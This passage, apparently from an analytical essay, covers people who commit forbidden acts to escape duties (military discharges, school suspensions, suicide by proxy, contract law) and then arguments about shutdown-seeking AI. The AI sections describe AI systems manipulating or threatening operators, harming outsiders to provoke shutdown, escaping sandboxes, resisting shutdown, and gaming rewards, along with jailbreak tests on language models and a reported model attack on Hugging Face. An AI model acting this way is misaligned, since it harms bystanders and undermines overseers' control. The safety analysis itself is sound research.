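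The reviewers said the reasons for the increase were unknown and would be hard to discover, because commanders did not investigate most of these cases in depth. They did not conclude that recruits were using the rule to escape service. One possible reason was that the forces no longer asked applicants about their orientation, so more gay recruits enlisted and declared themselves later. Discharges under the policy also made up only 0.7% of all discharges in the first year of service.

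A later Department of Defense table lists 4,426 uncharacterized discharges under the policy between 1994 and 2011, compared with 975 for homosexual conduct between 1980 and 1993. Part of the increase comes from a change in record-keeping rather than a rise in early departures. The Air Force had previously used the category "fraudulent enlistment" for recruits who denied being gay when they enlisted and then said they were gay soon afterwards.

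The department did examine motive when it had paid for someone's education or given them a bonus. It could recover the money from people who did not complete their service. A statement of homosexuality did not usually lead to repayment, but it could if officials determined that the person had made it in order to leave. The reviewers mention medical and law students who made such statements shortly after graduating. Repayment made leaving more expensive but did not keep them in the service.

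Officials had to investigate to establish motive, and critics said the officials intruded on the lives of people who were not contesting their discharge. The reviewers agreed that most such cases needed little or no investigation. They recommended that commanders get approval from the head of their military department before doing more than questioning the service member and anyone the member named. Discharges continued to rise, reaching 1,145 in 1998, according to *DoD Clarifies "Don't Ask, Don't Tell" Policy*, a report from DVIDS, the American military's media service.

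The rule unjustly excluded people for being open about their sexuality, so calling its use an abuse is too simple. A gay soldier who had to hide his partner, or who feared harassment, might disclose his sexuality in order to leave because the policy had made service intolerable. Officials could say that he was seeking a discharge, but the rule had created part of the burden he wanted to escape. Unlike a straight soldier who lied to avoid a deployment, he told the army the truth and only caused it to apply its own ban.

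Nearly 2,000 people received less than fully honourable discharges under the policy, according to the Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing. After the repeal in 2011, 85% of those who applied for a correction received some form of relief. Repeal also meant that service members could no longer obtain a discharge by saying they were gay.

### Suspension from school

Several studies have looked for signs that suspension encourages misbehaviour. *Suspensions and detentions in an urban, low-income school* (Atkins, McKay and colleagues, 2002) examined a year of disciplinary records for 314 pupils in the third to eighth grades. It compared 117 pupils who received no detention or suspension, 62 who received at least one in the autumn but none in the spring, and 75 who received at least one in both.

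In the autumn, teachers referred pupils who were punished only that season for discipline about as often as pupils who were punished again later in the year. By the winter and spring, the pupils punished only in the autumn had almost as few referrals as those who were never punished. Referrals of the pupils who were punished again rose throughout the year. Atkins and colleagues suggest that detentions and suspensions may have worked as rewards for these 75 pupils.

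The way the researchers formed the groups weakens this conclusion. Because pupils were sorted by whether they were punished in the spring, the groups would differ in spring referrals even if earlier punishment had no effect. Teachers and classmates also rated the repeatedly punished pupils as more aggressive and hyperactive, which might explain their behaviour even if punishment did not reward it. The study also combined suspension with detention, which doesn't get pupils out of lessons if it takes place after school.

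In *Speaking Out*, published by the principals' association NAESP, an educator describes Tom, a seventh-grader who missed 48 days of school between December and May, 42 of them because he was suspended. The educator believed Tom had learned that he could get a day off by acting up until the school sent him home. The 42 days of suspension make this plausible, but we do not know how Tom would have explained them.

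LiCalsi, Osher and Bailey (2021) used a stronger design in *An Empirical Examination of the Effects of Suspension and Suspension Severity*, comparing New York City pupils who had committed similar offences but received different punishments. The records covered 1.24 million incidents between 2009 and 2018, according to the American Institutes for Research's *AIR Study Finds More Severe Suspensions Have Greater Negative Effects*. The comparison between pupils suspended at home and those suspended inside the school is especially relevant to relief.

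Pupils who are sent home have usually done something worse than those kept in school, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. The researchers estimated each pupil's chance of being sent home from 80 variables, including the offence, past behaviour and attendance. Among pupils who stayed in school, they gave more weight to those with a higher chance of being sent home, so a pupil with an 80% chance counted as four pupils and one with a 20% chance counted as a quarter of a pupil. After this adjustment, the two groups closely resembled each other in the recorded facts.

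Middle-school pupils who were sent home had more reported misbehaviour in later years than similar pupils suspended inside the school. Longer suspensions at home had worse effects than shorter ones. Being sent home showed no effect on high-school pupils' behaviour, but it made them about three percentage points less likely to earn both maths and English credits the next year.

Relief could explain the middle-school result if some younger pupils welcomed being sent home. But suspended pupils may also fall behind or lose touch with teachers, and staff may watch them more closely when they return. None of the 80 variables records whether a pupil wanted to be in school, so the study could not test whether the damage was greatest among those who did not. The high-school result does not rule out relief either, because opposite effects on pupils who welcomed suspension and pupils who dreaded it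 could have cancelled out.

Other research has produced broadly similar findings but little evidence about motive. *Disciplinary behaviour management strategies in schools*, a systematic review, found three studies that linked suspension to more disruptive or less sociable behaviour. Many pupils in Collett's (2016) *Perceptions of Suspended Secondary Students Towards their School Disciplinary Absences* reported that their behaviour stayed the same or got worse after a suspension, including some who had wanted to improve it.

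Some pupils value suspension because it raises their status, not because it lets them miss lessons. In The Conversation's *School suspensions don't stop violence*, a researcher describes interviews with 30 children in southeast Michigan who had been suspended from school. A girl with more than 30 suspensions said they made her seem "more tough and popular", and a boy with 12 said his popularity had gone up. Suspending such pupils inside the school would keep them at work but might not change the effect on their reputation.

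Alternatives to suspension can also release a pupil from work. An opinion article in City Journal points out that a child who wants to avoid a maths worksheet escapes it just as well in a discussion circle as at home. As with time-out in parent training, the adult can prevent this by bringing the child back to the worksheet afterwards.

### Jury service

A criminal conviction can also release someone from jury service. Under US federal law, people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison cannot serve unless their civil rights have been restored. Someone could commit a crime to avoid being a juror, but nobody appears to have shown that this happens.

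People are unlikely to commit a serious crime to avoid jury service, because the service usually lasts days or weeks, while a conviction can mean losing their liberty and their job. An easier option is to ask the court to postpone their service or excuse them because of hardship, so the incentive has almost no practical importance.

### Romans who gave up their rank

In the early Roman Empire, the Senate banned senators and knights, the two highest orders, from performing on stage or fighting in the arena. The biographer Suetonius reports that some young men of both orders deliberately incurred a disgrace that removed their rank, to escape the ban (*Life of Tiberius*, chapter 35). He adds that some women registered in the sex trade to avoid the penalties that the law imposed on respectable married women.

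Tiberius responded by exiling both groups. Lowering the men's status further would have been useless, because losing status was how they got onto the stage. Exile took away other things they valued, including the chance to perform in Rome.

Suetonius wrote about a century later and gives no numbers, so we cannot tell from the passage how common the practice was. But he says that Tiberius wanted to stop people from taking refuge in the trick, which suggests that the emperor objected to the escape as well as the performances.

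### Killing in order to be executed

In early modern Germany and Scandinavia, some people who wanted to die committed murder so that the state would execute them. The historian Kathy Stuart calls this suicide by proxy. The Central European History Society's *2007-2008 Hans Rosenberg Article Prize Laudatio* (2025) summarises the reasoning she describes. Catholics and Lutherans generally believed that suicide led to damnation but that God could forgive a murderer. The victims were almost always children, because the killers believed a child was free of sin and would certainly go to heaven.

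In an interview published by UC Davis, Stuart explains that condemned prisoners received intensive spiritual counselling in the three days before their deaths. They confessed, received absolution and took communion. Someone who found life unbearable and feared damnation could therefore see execution, the state's heaviest penalty, as the only safe way to die.

Watt's review of Stuart's book *Suicide by Proxy in Early Modern Germany* says Stuart found about 400 cases, including nearly a hundred each in Hamburg and Vienna. Most date from the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries, and women committed the large majority. The killers typically turned themselves in, and none of the confessions came from torture. These surrenders and confessions are much clearer evidence of motive than school or army records usually provide.

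At first, some people who wanted to be executed confessed to witchcraft, bestiality or infanticide, whether or not they had done anything. By the early eighteenth century, such confessions were less likely to bring a death sentence, and from then on murdering a child was by far the most common method. According to a review of Tyge Krogh's book *A Lutheran Plague*, magistrates in Amsterdam refused to believe two people who confessed to killings they had invented. Magistrates could check whether a killing had happened more easily than they could find out why someone had committed a real one.

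The best evidence that the punishment itself was the attraction comes from Vienna. Some people there attacked a crucifix or defiled a consecrated communion wafer because the penalty was death. In six months of 1712, the authorities beheaded six women and a man for such acts. Soon afterwards, they began imprisoning offenders instead, and people who wanted to be executed turned from blasphemy to killing children.

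This change closely resembles an experiment in which the act stays the same but no longer brings release. It strongly suggests that the earlier offenders had wanted to be executed. It also shows the danger of closing one way out while leaving the burden and another way out in place. Breaking a crucifix killed nobody, but the new rule left murder as the surer way to execution.

Denmark at first tried to deter these murders by making executions more painful. Courts could order a soldier flogged weekly before his execution, or a civilian's flesh torn with hot tongs. According to ScienceNordic, this failed because people believed that greater suffering at an execution brought them closer to a guaranteed place in heaven, so the extra pain could make the punishment more attractive.

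Officials then considered ending the death penalty for such murders, but theologians and lawyers objected that God required the penalty. In 1767, Denmark ended it for "melancholy and other dismal persons" who killed only to be executed (the translation is from Executed Today, a blog about the history of executions). The new sentence was branding, a yearly whipping and hard labour in chains for life.

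Other murderers still faced execution, so the courts now had to decide why each person had killed. Defendants had reason to lie, either by hiding a wish to be executed or by claiming one to avoid execution. In the early nineteenth century, a murderer named Lycke denied that he had wished to die, but the court sentenced him under the 1767 law anyway. A prisoner named Hertz, who had killed in a Copenhagen jail, said that he no longer wanted to live and had expected to be executed. The court did not believe him and sentenced him to death, which was the sentence he wanted if he was telling the truth.

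How well the new penalty worked is unclear. Schleswig and Holstein, two duchies under the Danish king, adopted a similar law within days, but such murders continued there. Stuart attributes much of the decline in Hamburg and Vienna to the authorities cutting back the religious ceremonies around executions from the 1770s. This made an execution look less like a path to heaven, and so less appealing as a release, without requiring a court to judge anyone's motive.

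Historians also disagree about the causes. Stuart argues that strict moral discipline by church and state helped produce these crimes. Watt points out that Geneva had some of the strictest discipline in Europe but no surviving record of anyone committing a crime explicitly in order to be executed. Tine Reeh and Ralf Hemmingsen re-examined 21 Danish cases and found a wish to die in only a minority, and no sign that the killers saw execution as a short cut to salvation. The motive may therefore have been less common than the number of cases suggests.

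### Denying the benefit of a wrong

Courts in many countries recognise the principle that nobody may profit from their own wrong. New York's highest court applied it in *Riggs v. Palmer* in 1889. Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather, who had left him most of the estate but might have changed the will. The law on wills did not exclude murderers, but the majority refused to let Palmer inherit. A dissenting judge argued that the criminal law already provided a punishment and that the court had no authority to add another.

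Palmer wanted property, not release from a duty, but the same remedy can apply to both. The court took away his gain instead of increasing his punishment. When someone does wrong to escape a task, the equivalent is to keep the task in force, as when an employer punishes an insult but keeps the worker on.

A closer parallel is the doctrine of frustration in contract law, which ends a contract if an unexpected event makes it impossible to perform, as when a fire destroys a hired hall. A party who caused the event cannot use it to get out of the contract. In *Maritime National Fish v Ocean Trawlers* (1935), a Canadian company had hired a trawler that needed a fishing licence. The company received only three licences for its five boats, gave them to three of the others, and then claimed that the lack of a licence released it from the hire contract. The Privy Council, the final court of appeal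 for much of the British Empire, rejected the claim because the company had chosen to leave the hired trawler without a licence.

The judges had to establish only that the company's own choice had caused the problem, not that the company had wanted to escape the contract. Causation is often easier to prove than motive, but a rule based on causation also applies to people who had an innocent reason for their choice.

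A similar difficulty arises in criminal law when someone creates the circumstances that would excuse him. Suppose a man starts a fire that threatens a village, then burns a neighbour's field to stop the fire from spreading. Burning the field would normally be justified because it saved the village, but he caused the danger. Denying him any defence would treat a man who dropped a match by accident the same as one who wanted an excuse to destroy the field.

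Paul Robinson's 1985 article *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* proposes judging the two acts separately. The man would keep his defence for burning the field, because by then it was the right thing to do. But he would be responsible for starting the fire, according to what he knew and intended when he started it. If he started it so that he could burn the field, he would be guilty of deliberately destroying the field. If he started it through carelessness, he would be guilty only of carelessness.

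Under the law on malingering, an army may have to release a soldier who has really disabled himself, because he can no longer serve, but it can still punish him for causing the disability in order to escape. Releasing him avoids sending an unfit man into danger. However, punishment then depends on what he intended before the injury, which is often the hardest fact to prove.

### Proving motive or avoiding the question

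Investigators who test for motive can accuse more innocent people than guilty ones, even if they are fairly accurate. Suppose 1,000 men qualify for an exemption, and 50 of them caused the qualifying condition on purpose. If investigators identify 80% of the cheats and accuse 5% of the honest men, they will catch 40 cheats and accuse about 48 honest men. They would also have to question many people about private matters, as American commanders did.

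An authority that can keep the duty in force does not need to ask about motive. South Korea did this when it stopped excusing men with tattoos, and the United States did it when it stopped discharging people for being gay. Both changes were easy to justify because the excluded people could do the work. The approach is less suitable when the prohibited act shows that the person is dangerous, or when the exemption protects people who cannot do the job. An army that ignored every injury would stop some malingering but would also send disabled men to fight.

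A legal alternative can also spare officials from having to judge motives. Many countries with conscription offer civilian service to people who object to military service. Latvia sets the same length for both, eleven months, while Serbia's recent law requires 75 days of military service or 150 days of civilian service. A longer civilian term discourages people who merely want an easier time, but it also penalises sincere objectors. If it is long enough, breaking the law may again look better than the legal alternative.

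Some burdens have no acceptable exit of this kind. The people who killed children in Vienna wanted to die, and no humane authority would have made death easier to obtain. They needed relief from the despair that made life a burden.

### What the records leave out

Official records contain only the cases that somebody noticed. South Korean court files include men convicted of getting tattoos to avoid service, but not those who did so without arousing suspicion. If convictions rise, more men may be trying to avoid service, or prosecutors may be looking harder. Records can also exaggerate the problem when officials suspect a motive that was not there.

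It is also unclear how many people faced the same incentive and did not act on it. American schools gave out-of-school suspensions to about 2.4 million pupils in 2021–22, according to *Interventions to Address Racism in Disciplinary Actions in K-12 Schools*, a systematic review. A few stories like Tom's cannot show what share of those pupils wanted to be suspended. Truancy is only one reason for suspension. *The RUMERTIME Process as a Protective Factor in School Attendance Problems* analysed 258 explanations of why particular pupils were in danger of suspension, and only 12% mentioned attendance problems.

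The totals can be uncertain. The Defense Department's 1998 review gives 597 discharges for homosexual conduct in 1994, but a contemporary DVIDS report cites the same review as giving 617.

Even an imperfect total can set an upper limit on the size of the problem. The GAO, which audits the American government for Congress, counted about 9,500 discharges for homosexual conduct between 1994 and 2003, out of 2.37 million separations from the armed forces. If all 9,500 people had declared their homosexuality only in order to leave, which is very unlikely, they would have made up 0.4% of separations.

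## AI systems that want to be shut down: the arguments

When an AI system misbehaves, its operator can usually shut it down. Most writing about this safeguard is about whether the system would resist. In an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off-switch, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. A system that would rather be off than do its task will not resist shutdown, but it may misbehave so that its operator shuts it down.

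In the formal model, an employer can raise f, a worker's loss from the sanction, to deter him from misconduct even if he wants to be dismissed. A system that wants only to be off loses nothing when the operator shuts it down, so f is zero. The operator cannot raise f, because a system that is off cannot be shut down any further. Closer monitoring makes misconduct more attractive, because it raises the chance that the system will be caught and shut down.

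A preference for being shut down could arise by accident, for instance from the consistently negative rewards that Martin and colleagues studied. Some philosophers have also proposed creating it on purpose.

### Manipulation and harm

Nate Soares and colleagues raised an early objection in *Corrigibility* (2015), a paper about AI systems that let people correct them or turn them off. According to *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024), Soares and colleagues imagined a system that values its ordinary work until someone presses a shutdown button, and values being off after that. If being off counts for much more than the work, the system would rather have the button pressed, so it will try to manipulate people into pressing it.

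Critics in online discussions have taken the objection further, arguing that a system that wants to be switched off can do something terrible instead of persuading its operator. The worse the act, the more certain the operator is to switch it off.

An AI system that makes a threat usually risks being shut down. Suppose a system that wants to make staples threatens to blow up a building unless it gets money for a factory. Its operator will try to shut it down, which would stop it from making staples. If a system that wants to be off threatens to blow up the building, the operator's best defence is still to shut it down, but this gives the system what it wants.

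Operators could respond by shutting the system down as soon as it makes a believable threat. The threat would then work like a permitted exit, and nobody would be hurt. But a system that can be shut down whenever it asks has as little reason to work as Allan had when he could ask for breaks.

### Shutdown as the only final goal

The philosophers Goldstein and Robinson think these problems are manageable. They propose building systems whose only final goal, the only thing they pursue for its own sake, is to be shut down. The designer puts barriers between the system and its off-switch and removes them once the system has done enough useful work. Goldstein and Robinson call this approach "beneficial goal misalignment" because the system does not share its users' aims and works for them only in order to be shut down.

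Proponents see three advantages in giving an AI system the goal of being shut down. The first is that shutdown is easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing. A designer could, for example, define shutdown as the system's use of computing power falling below a threshold. To train the system, the designer could put a shutdown button in its environment and give it a large reward for pressing it. But if the system came to value pressing the button instead of being off, it might disable the shutdown mechanism so that it could keep pressing.

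The second advantage is that a system whose goal is to be shut down stops acting once it reaches that goal. By contrast, a system told to make a thousand paperclips can never be quite certain it has succeeded, so it may keep counting them or making spares, and use up resources that people need.

A system that wants to be shut down could still cause trouble first. If it feared it would get only one attempt, it might try to overpower people before trying to shut itself down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that an attempt without this step is more likely to succeed, because people may stop a system that tries to overpower them. A system that wanted only a temporary shutdown might also set up defences against being permanently disabled while it was off. They think a desire for permanent shutdown is less dangerous, but it would give the system a reason to harm anyone who might restart it. They also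 acknowledge that a system that regarded all its copies as itself might try to destroy the world to ensure that none survived.

The third advantage is that the off-switch can serve as a tripwire for dangerous abilities. Suppose a designer who worries that a system will learn to hack locks the shutdown button in a safe that can be broken into only by cracking its codes, and offers the system access in exchange for completing tasks. As long as the system cannot hack, it has to work to get access. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and switches itself off, which shows people that it had the ability.

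### Whether the forbidden act is harmless

Breaking into the safe does almost no damage if the safe holds only an off-button. The operator loses a useful system and learns something important about it. An attack on an outside company may take the same skill, but it harms the company even if the system only wanted to be shut down. The tripwire therefore protects people only if breaking into the safe is the system's easiest way to get shut down.

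Other versions of the tripwire are less clearly harmless. Goldstein and Robinson imagine a robot in a locked room with a shutdown button on the other side of the door. A robot that picks the lock hurts nobody, but one that breaks down the door might injure someone behind it. They also imagine a system that can shut itself down only by disobeying an order not to. They recognise that this design gives the system a reason to manipulate people into withdrawing the order.

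A system that wants to be shut down might manipulate people into doing it. For example, a system that is supposed to draw cute pictures of animals might draw disturbing ones so that people will turn it off. Proponents of such systems reply that this failure is safe, and that designers can learn from it and build a new version that gains less from disturbing pictures than from doing its job.

This reply works well for the pictures, at least if the people who see them are adults testing the system. It is much weaker for an attack on outsiders, because the first victims are harmed before any redesign. Redesign may also close one route and leave a worse one open, as happened in Vienna when blasphemy no longer brought a death sentence.

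Goldstein and Robinson suggest that the redesign could include a *slow shutdown*. After misconduct, the operator would cut the system's computing power until it was barely running and could no longer manipulate anyone or speed up its own shutdown. The system would then reach its goal later by misbehaving than by working.

Suppose a system wants to be off as soon as possible, and the slow shutdown lasts 200 hours. This figure is made up to show how the incentive might work.

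| Hours until the system is off | Misconduct brings immediate shutdown | Misconduct brings slow shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the work | 100 | 100 |
| Breaking into the safe | 30 | 30 |
| Drawing disturbing pictures | 10 | 210 |
| Attacking an outside company | 2 | 202 |

The system attacks the company if shutdown is immediate. If shutdown is slow, it breaks into the safe if it can and otherwise finishes the work. This is the behavior Goldstein and Robinson want.

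Slow shutdown works only if the system believes that the operator will stick to it. An operator facing a serious attack may well cut the power at once. If the system puts the chance of that above 51%, attacking the company brings shutdown sooner on average than finishing the work. Slow shutdown is therefore likely to be least convincing for the most harmful acts. The reduced computing power also has to stay above the threshold that counts as shutdown, or the system gets what it wants as soon as the operator makes the reduction.

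Goldstein and Robinson argue that manipulation would be a decisive objection only if nobody could design an environment that prevents it, which they doubt anyone can easily show. But a designer also needs some reason to believe that a particular environment works. It fails if the system finds even one harmful way to provoke a shutdown that is better for it than doing the work.

They also suggest using shutdown-seeking systems only to test the development process, and then building systems with other goals for public use, which would have no tripwire. The proposal is probably safest in this form, because most of what a system could do in a closed laboratory would not reach outsiders. But laboratories are not always closed. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested at the time.

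A shutdown-seeking system might also build other AI systems to help with its work, and these could keep running after it was shut down. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to make them shutdown-seeking too, because it would face the same safety problems that people do. But a system that cares only about its own shutdown has little reason to care what its helpers do afterwards.

### Shutdown first, work second

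*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a system whose primary goal is to be shut down and whose secondary goal, if it can't achieve that, is to be as helpful as possible. The system does helpful work because it has failed to reach the off-button, so nobody has to promise it shutdown as a reward.

Conitzer, a computer scientist, places the system inside two nested sandboxes, or closed computing environments. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that a system with any worrying ability can break out of it. The off-button is outside the inner sandbox but inside the outer one, which is as strong as the designers can make it.

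To catch a system that is learning to manipulate people, for example, the designers could set puzzles about what people believe and intend. Solving the puzzles would open the inner sandbox. The puzzles would have to be easier than manipulating the system's users, or the system might manipulate the users first.

Conitzer sets out conditions under which nobody would ever build a dangerous system. For every dangerous combination of abilities, there has to be a weaker combination for which all of the following are true:

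- A system with at least the weaker abilities can break out of the inner sandbox.
- Developers finish testing a system whose abilities lie between the weaker and the dangerous combination before they try anything stronger.
- That system breaks out and presses the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

If these assumptions hold, the developers see a system shut itself down before their systems reach the dangerous level, and they stop development. Conitzer calls the assumptions strong and uses them to show how hard a foolproof arrangement would be. Designers would have to foresee every dangerous ability, and systems' abilities would have to grow without suddenly jumping past the level that opens the inner sandbox.

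Provocation is a problem for the first condition because a system may need less skill to get itself switched off by doing harm than to break out of a sandbox. A customer-service system could send abuse to thousands of customers without being able to crack a code or solve a puzzle about other people's beliefs. An outer sandbox would not stop it, because it has to be able to send messages to do its job.

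A narrower goal might help. Conitzer considers giving the system the goal of shutting itself down by pressing the button, instead of shutdown by any means. If the operator switched the system off after a harmful act, the system would have missed its goal, so it would gain nothing by provoking the operator. But it would also have a reason to resist the operator until it had pressed the button, which brings back the problem of the coffee robot.

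The last condition depends on how people respond when a system shuts itself down. Its developers may strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the system. If they do this repeatedly, they remove the early warning and end up with a more capable system that still wants to shut itself down. Conitzer also worries that people could come to depend on a system that works well for years and then finds a way to switch itself off. He therefore prefers puzzles that a system solves either at once or never.

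He is less worried that the system will waste its time trying to escape. A good decision-maker would soon give up and turn to its second goal, and companies have a commercial reason to build systems that do so.

### Indifference to shutdown

Another approach is to make a system that is indifferent to whether it is on or off. Soares and colleagues proposed a version called *utility indifference*, which adjusts the value of shutdown to match the value of carrying on. For example, if carrying on is worth 8 and shutdown is worth 3, adding 5 to the value of shutdown makes the two equal.

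The adjustment has to change whenever the value of the work changes. If the work becomes harder, so that carrying on is worth only 6, a fixed addition of 5 still leaves shutdown worth 8, and the system has a reason to seek shutdown. If the work becomes more rewarding, the system has a reason to resist shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson accept that exact indifference would avoid manipulation, but they think it would be considerably harder to train than a simple desire to be shut down.

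*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems that explain why indifference is fragile. In the first, a system can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. Suppose the chance of shutdown is 0.5 if the system leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it tries to prevent shutdown and 0.9 if it tries to cause it. If being off is worth 10 and carrying on is worth 8, these choices have expected values of 9, 8.2 and 9.8, so the system tries to cause shutdown. If the two values are swapped, the system tries to prevent shutdown. It has no reason to interfere only when the values are equal.

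The second theorem shows that a useful system would rarely be in that position. Imagine a system that discovers zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. To be useful, the system should prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with four. It must then prefer a long run with five facts to that short run, and the short run to a long run with three. Each short run can therefore match at most one long run, so the system can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers either the short run or the long one.

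A useful system has to be patient, accepting some losses now for larger gains later. Thornley's third theorem is that any patient system will sometimes accept a loss now to cause or prevent a later shutdown, and that a more patient system will accept a larger loss. The effort of interfering with the shutdown button may therefore not be enough to deter a patient system.

The theorems depend on conditions that a designer could try to break. One condition is that the system cares only about what happens after it interferes with the button, not about the interference itself. Designers could train it to dislike interfering, but Thornley doubts that they could confirm the dislike was strong and general enough. To prevent harm, the dislike would have to cover every harmful way of getting people to press the button.

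Another condition is that the system can compare any two outcomes, so if it prefers neither, it values them equally. People do not always meet this condition. Someone may have no preference between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician, and still have none after the doctor's salary rises slightly. If she had valued the two careers equally, the higher salary would have made her prefer becoming a doctor. Thornley is exploring whether training an AI system to have similar gaps in its preferences between short and long runs would stop it from interfering with shutdown.

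Researchers have trained agents in small grid worlds to collect coins while showing no preference between shorter and longer runs. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that this neutrality can make a system less useful. In Thorstad's example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it to collect both coins, but a neutral agent chooses the length at random, so it often stops early and collects fewer coins on average. Adding coins to the long run can increase this loss without limit, because the neutral agent still does not choose the long run more often.

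### Following the operator's instruction

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) make the value of shutdown depend on what the operator has asked for. They use an assistance game, a model where an AI system tries to satisfy a person's preferences but must learn them from the person's choices. Their system must never block a shutdown the person wants or cause one she doesn't want. Her preferences about the task must also be independent of whether she wants the system on or off.

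Benavoli and colleagues prove that a system can meet all these requirements only if the value it places on shutdown changes with the instruction. One way to do this is to add a bonus for following the instruction. If the best result in a task is worth 10 more than the worst, the bonus has to exceed 10. With three such tasks, it has to exceed 30, so no fixed bonus is enough for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus would not work either, because the system would then value good and bad results equally.

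Their solution ranks obedience to the shutdown instruction above everything else and uses the task only to break ties. Like Alcaraz's method, which compares violations before reward, it gives the system no reason to disobey, even when the task is very unpleasant. Disobeying here would mean switching itself off against the operator's wishes.

But the ranking does not clearly rule out manipulation. In the model, the person gives her instruction before the system acts. A real system might be able to change the instruction by frightening her or harming someone else. Shutting down would then count as obedience, and the ranking gives obedience the same value whichever instruction she gives. Preventing this would require a further rule about how the system may influence her.

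A system could also mistakenly learn to seek shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues describe training data that records people's choices but leaves out whether they had asked for shutdown. If people in the data mostly preferred shutdown, the system may learn that shutdown is good in general and try to cause it when nobody wants it.

### Approaching shutdown without reaching it

A system trained to seek shutdown might instead stay on. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) examine systems rewarded for steps towards a goal as well as for the goal itself. If a step is easy to repeat and the goal is not, the system may earn the most reward by repeating the step.

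The main example has a waiting state, an intermediate state and a goal. Leaving the waiting state takes 100 tries on average, each step in the intermediate state loses 1 point, and the goal earns 100 points but sends the system back to wait. A full round therefore takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 a step. If the designer's reward function mistakenly gives 5 points for the intermediate state instead of taking 1 away, because that state leads to something good, a full round scores about 1.03 points a step, while staying in the intermediate state scores 5 points a step. The system therefore stays there and actually loses 1 point every step.

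Marklund and colleagues describe a similar result in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb a ladder to get a key. An agent with a reward function learned from people's judgements stayed at the top of the ladder. Reaching the top was a step towards finishing the level, but finishing ended the game and all further reward.

Shutdown also ends all further reward. Suppose a system gets 50 points for pressing its off-button and, by mistake, 1 point for every step it spends near the button. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying near the button forever is worth 100 points, so the system never presses it. Marklund and colleagues present this as a possibility but did not train a system to test it. It would be a serious problem for Goldstein and Robinson's tripwire, because a system that had learned to hack could open the safe, leave the button alone and keep running with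 its new ability.

### How strong the motive has to be

The objections to shutdown-seeking AI are strongest when the system cares only about being shut down. Goldstein and Robinson's system is designed this way, so no concern for other people competes with its desire for shutdown. A system that developed this desire by accident would probably have other goals too. If it valued shutdown at 10 and counted harming a stranger as a loss of 15, it would not harm a stranger to be shut down.

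Thorstad makes a similar point about systems that resist shutdown. Even if staying on would help a system with one of its goals, it might not resist, because its choice also depends on its other goals and how much weight it gives them. To conclude that it would resist even when its actions were leading to a catastrophe, one also has to assume that it cares little about the people affected.

He also distinguishes what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers after a request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a system might prefer to be off but keep working when its operator asks it to. Thornley's first theorem does not apply to a system that cares about the request itself, because it is not indifferent to how it behaves towards the button.

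Not every attempt to cause shutdown is misconduct. Thorstad's version of the problem omits the ban on causing shutdown, because a system whose actions would lead to a catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to switch it off. It could do this harmlessly by warning the operator about the danger.

These arguments show what follows if a system has certain preferences, but it would take experiments to show whether any system has them. Thornley's proofs apply to every agent that meets his conditions, but they cannot show whether a trained language model does. Goldstein and Robinson's proposal also depends on the untested claim that rewarding a system for pressing a button would make it want to be off.

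Designers can give a system a harmless way to shut down that is always open and at least as quick and certain as any harmful one. The system's wish to be off then gives it no reason to do harm, however strong that wish is. The drawback is that the system may shut down at any time and leave work undone. Barriers and sandboxes recover some of that work by making the harmless exit harder to reach, but each one also makes the harmful exits more attractive by comparison.

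## Tests of language models

Showing that relief from an unwanted task explains a prohibited act requires establishing three links. Researchers have tested the first two in language models more directly than the third, which is the model's motive.

### Models with a way to leave

Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, gave models a way to leave conversations to test whether the models find some of them unwelcome. In one method, the model could call a tool (a small function supplied with the conversation). In another, it could write a particular code word. In the third, the researchers paused the conversation after each reply and inserted a message to ask the model whether it wanted to continue.

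In one study, three openly available models replied to each user message from real conversations between people and older OpenAI models. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method.

These rates are probably too high. The earlier replies came from a different model, and in a separate check this sometimes raised the rate of leaving as much as fourfold, for reasons Ensign and colleagues could not fully explain. The inserted question also produced false exits. For example, if a user had been asking for sentences to be rephrased, the model might rephrase the question about leaving instead of answering it. Of the 8,319 conversations that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B appeared to choose to leave, 1,852 were mistakes of this kind. After allowing for both problems, Ensign and colleagues estimated the real rates at 0.06% to 7%.

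A follow-up test covered many more models, using 1,630 single requests based on the situations that had led models to leave. The median rate of leaving was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for openly available ones. About 90% of the requests asked for something harmful, such as help with fraud, so the rates are better evidence of how models respond to objectionable requests than of how they respond to tedious or difficult work.

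A model can also refuse a harmful request without leaving the conversation, and refusing is often enough to avoid the task. But in up to 13% of the real conversations, depending on the model and method, the model left without having refused anything.

Ensign and colleagues found that two Qwen models left conversations without refusing more often when jailbreaks made refusal harder. Jailbreaks are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training. With some of them, the rate of leaving without refusing rose as high as 34%, from a baseline between 0% and 2%. We would expect this if the models left because they were less able to refuse. But jailbreaks are unusual in a conversation and may themselves prompt a model to leave. The rate is also an estimate, because a model that calls the tool for leaving may write nothing else. The researchers therefore measured refusals in separate runs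 and multiplied the probability of leaving by the probability of not refusing.

### Why leaving does not establish distress

The models in these tests could not leave. The instructions for the tool and the code word said that using either one "will not actually affect the continuation of this specific interaction". Choosing to leave was therefore more like answering a survey question than escaping a task.

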